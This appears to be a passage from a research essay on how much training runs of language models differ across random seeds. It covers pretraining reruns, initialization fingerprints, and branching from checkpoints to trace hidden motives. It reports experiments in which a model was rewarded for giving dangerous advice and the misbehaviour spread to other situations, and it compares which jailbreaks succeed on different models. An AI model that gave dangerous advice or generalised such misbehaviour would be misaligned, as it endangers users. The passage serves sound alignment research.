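More recent experiments have repeated pretraining itself. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of the smaller Pythia models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original models, they had ten seeds per size. They kept the text, code and settings the same and varied the initial weights and the make-up of the batches.

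The runs were mostly alike. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, went through the same phases of learning at about the same steps, and had similar internal representations of grammar and meaning. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both because of sudden spikes in error during training. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, but two cases are too few to tell whether larger models are more prone to these spikes.

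Models with similar scores often gave different answers to individual questions. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 to the end of training, κ between models trained with different seeds was around 0.5. On questions with four options and evenly spread answers, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so two models chose the same option about 62 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since these models are weak. A model's answers between steps 1,000 and 10,000 agreed with its own final answers to about the same degree.

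Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the ten seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and the rest goes to a single alternative, the divergence of the first from the second is about 0.53 bits. They found four phases.

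| Training step | How the models compare |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Alike, because all give nearly equal probability to every token |
| 16 to 256 | Increasingly alike, as they learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Less alike, as each begins to use context in its own way |
| After 2,000 | Slowly more alike again |

In the third phase, the models moved apart while each became better at predicting text. In the fourth, larger models converged faster, while the smallest never converged and ended about as far apart as they began. If this trend continued, commercial models, which are far larger, would be very similar from one run to the next. That is a long extrapolation from 410 million weights, and it would not cover everything the models do. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models converged well on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but ended training further apart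 on rare words than they started.

Some internal mechanisms form at predictable times. An induction head is a circuit that continues repeated patterns, so if A was followed by B earlier in a text, the head makes B more probable when A appears again. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the amount of text a model has processed when these heads appear depends on two settings:

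tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed points was 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The timing was also stable in the six configurations for which Aoyama and colleagues tried three seeds. In this case a person could predict when a mechanism would form from two numbers in the training settings.

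Even a temporary error can recur when training is rerun. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which small models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The dip appeared in all nine runs it tested of the 160-million-weight Pythia model. Three of the runs differed in the seed, three in the order of the data and three in the initial weights. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7 per cent and ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 per cent across runs, so the seed affected the size of the dip but not whether it occurred.

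### Results that differ

The initial weights can leave a trace that survives training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random text to untrained networks and recorded which token each network gave the highest probability. In one network, the most common top token came up 58.5 times as often as chance would predict, and a different seed produced a different top token. These preferences partly survived training, and Li and colleagues used them to tell apart models that differed only in their initial weights. Such a trace can identify a model without affecting anything people care about.

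How much the starting point affects the trained model depends on the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained small image-recognition networks from initial weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every network fitted its training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 to 58.6 per cent depending on the initial size. With Adam, an optimiser of the kind most language-model developers use, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned standard recipe eliminated the difference. Das and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights, not the random draw, so their result is compatible with the fingerprints that Li and colleagues found.

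Reinforcement learning varies more, partly because the model generates its own training data, so an early difference changes what it learns from later. To test ways of stopping bad behaviour from spreading to other situations, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, rewarded a model with 120 billion weights for giving dangerous advice. The misbehaviour began at widely different points across seeds. One method prevented the spread in every run. Each of the other methods that had some success, including the inoculation prompting described earlier, failed to prevent it in at least one run.

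In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded the model for following precise formatting instructions, and it got steadily better at this in every run. They note that an average across runs describes this ability well, whereas an average of the misbehaviour would combine qualitatively different outcomes.

Attitudes and biases vary to an intermediate degree. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that mixed political views in eleven proportions and repeated every stage with three seeds. The share of answers that agreed with the Democratic side typically had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. In the experiment on cognitive biases, Itzhak and colleagues found that, on identical data, some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores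 averaged over three seeds correlated strongly with those of the fully fine-tuned model, which suggests that the data determined a tendency and the seed determined how strongly one model showed it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared which requests models refused. The correlation was 0.984 between two models post-trained from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data.

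### On which side motives are likely to fall

The table arranges some of these properties by how much they varied between runs on the same data.

| Property | Difference between runs |
|---|---|
| When induction heads form | Very small |
| Ability to follow formatting instructions | Small |
| Overall accuracy on tests | Small, with two outliers in 50 runs |
| Political agreement | Small to moderate |
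| Answers to individual questions | Moderate |
| Probabilities of rare words | Large |
| Whether trained misbehaviour spreads to other situations | Present in some runs and absent in others |

Training acts constantly on the properties near the top. Nearly every batch contains repeated patterns and common words, and the reward for following instructions applied in every episode of the second experiment. If a run starts to drift from one of these properties, the next batches correct it. Training rarely or never corrects drift in the properties near the bottom.

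Training also leaves many differences between motives uncorrected. In CoinRun, for example, nothing in training would have pushed an agent from running right to seeking the coin. Motives that differ only in situations absent from training probably belong near the bottom of the table, while a general tendency to do what users ask probably belongs near the top.

There are two reasons to doubt this. First, a learner with a strong enough bias can settle a choice the same way every time even when the data leave it open, as in Hubinger's coloured shapes example, and nobody knows how strong the bias is between most pairs of motives. Second, the differences that O'Brien and colleagues saw may be partly due to timing. They trained every model for a fixed number of steps, so a run in which misbehaviour began late may have stopped before it spread. Longer training might have made the runs more alike,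 but that would help a reader of the record only if developers trained their models for that long.

When training strongly favours a behaviour, reruns reproduce it, even if it is bad. Rewarding dangerous advice without any countermeasure drove misbehaviour close to its maximum on average, both on the trained task and elsewhere. The random seed matters most when opposing influences are nearly balanced, as they were when O'Brien and colleagues combined that reward with a method meant to contain its effects.

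### How few runs anyone has repeated

Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because they could not afford more. They mention ten runs with 7 billion weights each, but the developers have not released the checkpoints. O'Brien and colleagues used a much larger model but repeated only its reinforcement learning. Developers of the most capable models have little reason to pay for a second pretraining run that differs only in its seed.

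Ten runs are also too few to rule out a rare motive. If none of ten models has motive B, the chance that a run produces it could still be as high as 26 per cent, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 1 per cent, a developer would need 299 runs, none of which produced motive B. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took 47 days, so 299 runs of that length, one after another, would take about 38 years.

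Most of these experiments measured accuracy, word probabilities, refusals or the rate of harmful answers, not motives. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites tests in which one finished model's accuracy changed by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and type of chips, so some of the differences between training runs may come from the testing. But two models that behave identically on every test may still differ in ways that only further training brings out.

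### Restarting from a checkpoint

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show how to look for such hidden differences without repeating a whole run. They took a checkpoint of a model with 1 billion weights after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and continued training from it in six separate branches. They trained each branch on 500 million more tokens, about 1 per cent of the earlier total, from a different source, such as ordinary web text or safety text containing critiques and revisions of harmful answers. After identical fine-tuning, all six scored within about one point of one another on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

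Lu and colleagues next gave every branch the same preference tuning, which rewarded helpfulness and made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch. The gap was wider when they instead used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, with falls of 16.9 and 6.1 points. A developer who tested the two models before this last stage would have seen no meaningful difference between them.

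The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same safety text and the same ordinary text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusals fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and by about 36 when it came first. The advantage of the safety text shrank as the added text became a smaller share of the total, from 9.1 points when they branched after 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 when they branched after 4 trillion. The models trained on the safety text also refused more harmless requests, so they retained a general readiness to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

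A developer can make identical copies of the system whose motives are in question, change a single condition in training, and see what results. The developer can also repeat each branch with several seeds and save every intermediate state. Lenski's group could do something close to this with frozen bacteria. Biologists can compare existing people, but they cannot divide an ancestral human population into identical copies, change one condition and see what its descendants are like.

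Branching also takes less time than starting again. Ten full reruns of Olmo 3 would take about 560 days on the original computers, while ten reruns of post-training alone would take about 90. But repeating only the later stages would miss any variation that arose during pretraining.

Restarting from several checkpoints could show when a motive became likely. Suppose one run in ten ends in motive B when training starts from scratch, but nine in ten do when training restarts from the halfway point of a particular run. Something in the first half of that run must have made motive B likely, and the developer can restart from a quarter of the way through to narrow the search. If the odds rise at a single point, eight rounds of halving are enough to find it among Pythia's 154 checkpoints. With ten restarts per round, this would take 80 partial runs, which is affordable only for small models. The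 developer would also need a reliable test for the motive.

The search would still leave a lot to read. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model processed about 2.1 billion tokens between one and the next, which would take a person more than 50 working years to read. A developer who had found the right stretch could rerun it, save checkpoints more often, and repeat the search. They could then look for the documents responsible using data attribution with MAGIC, which was accurate over stretches of 100 steps, though not over a full run.
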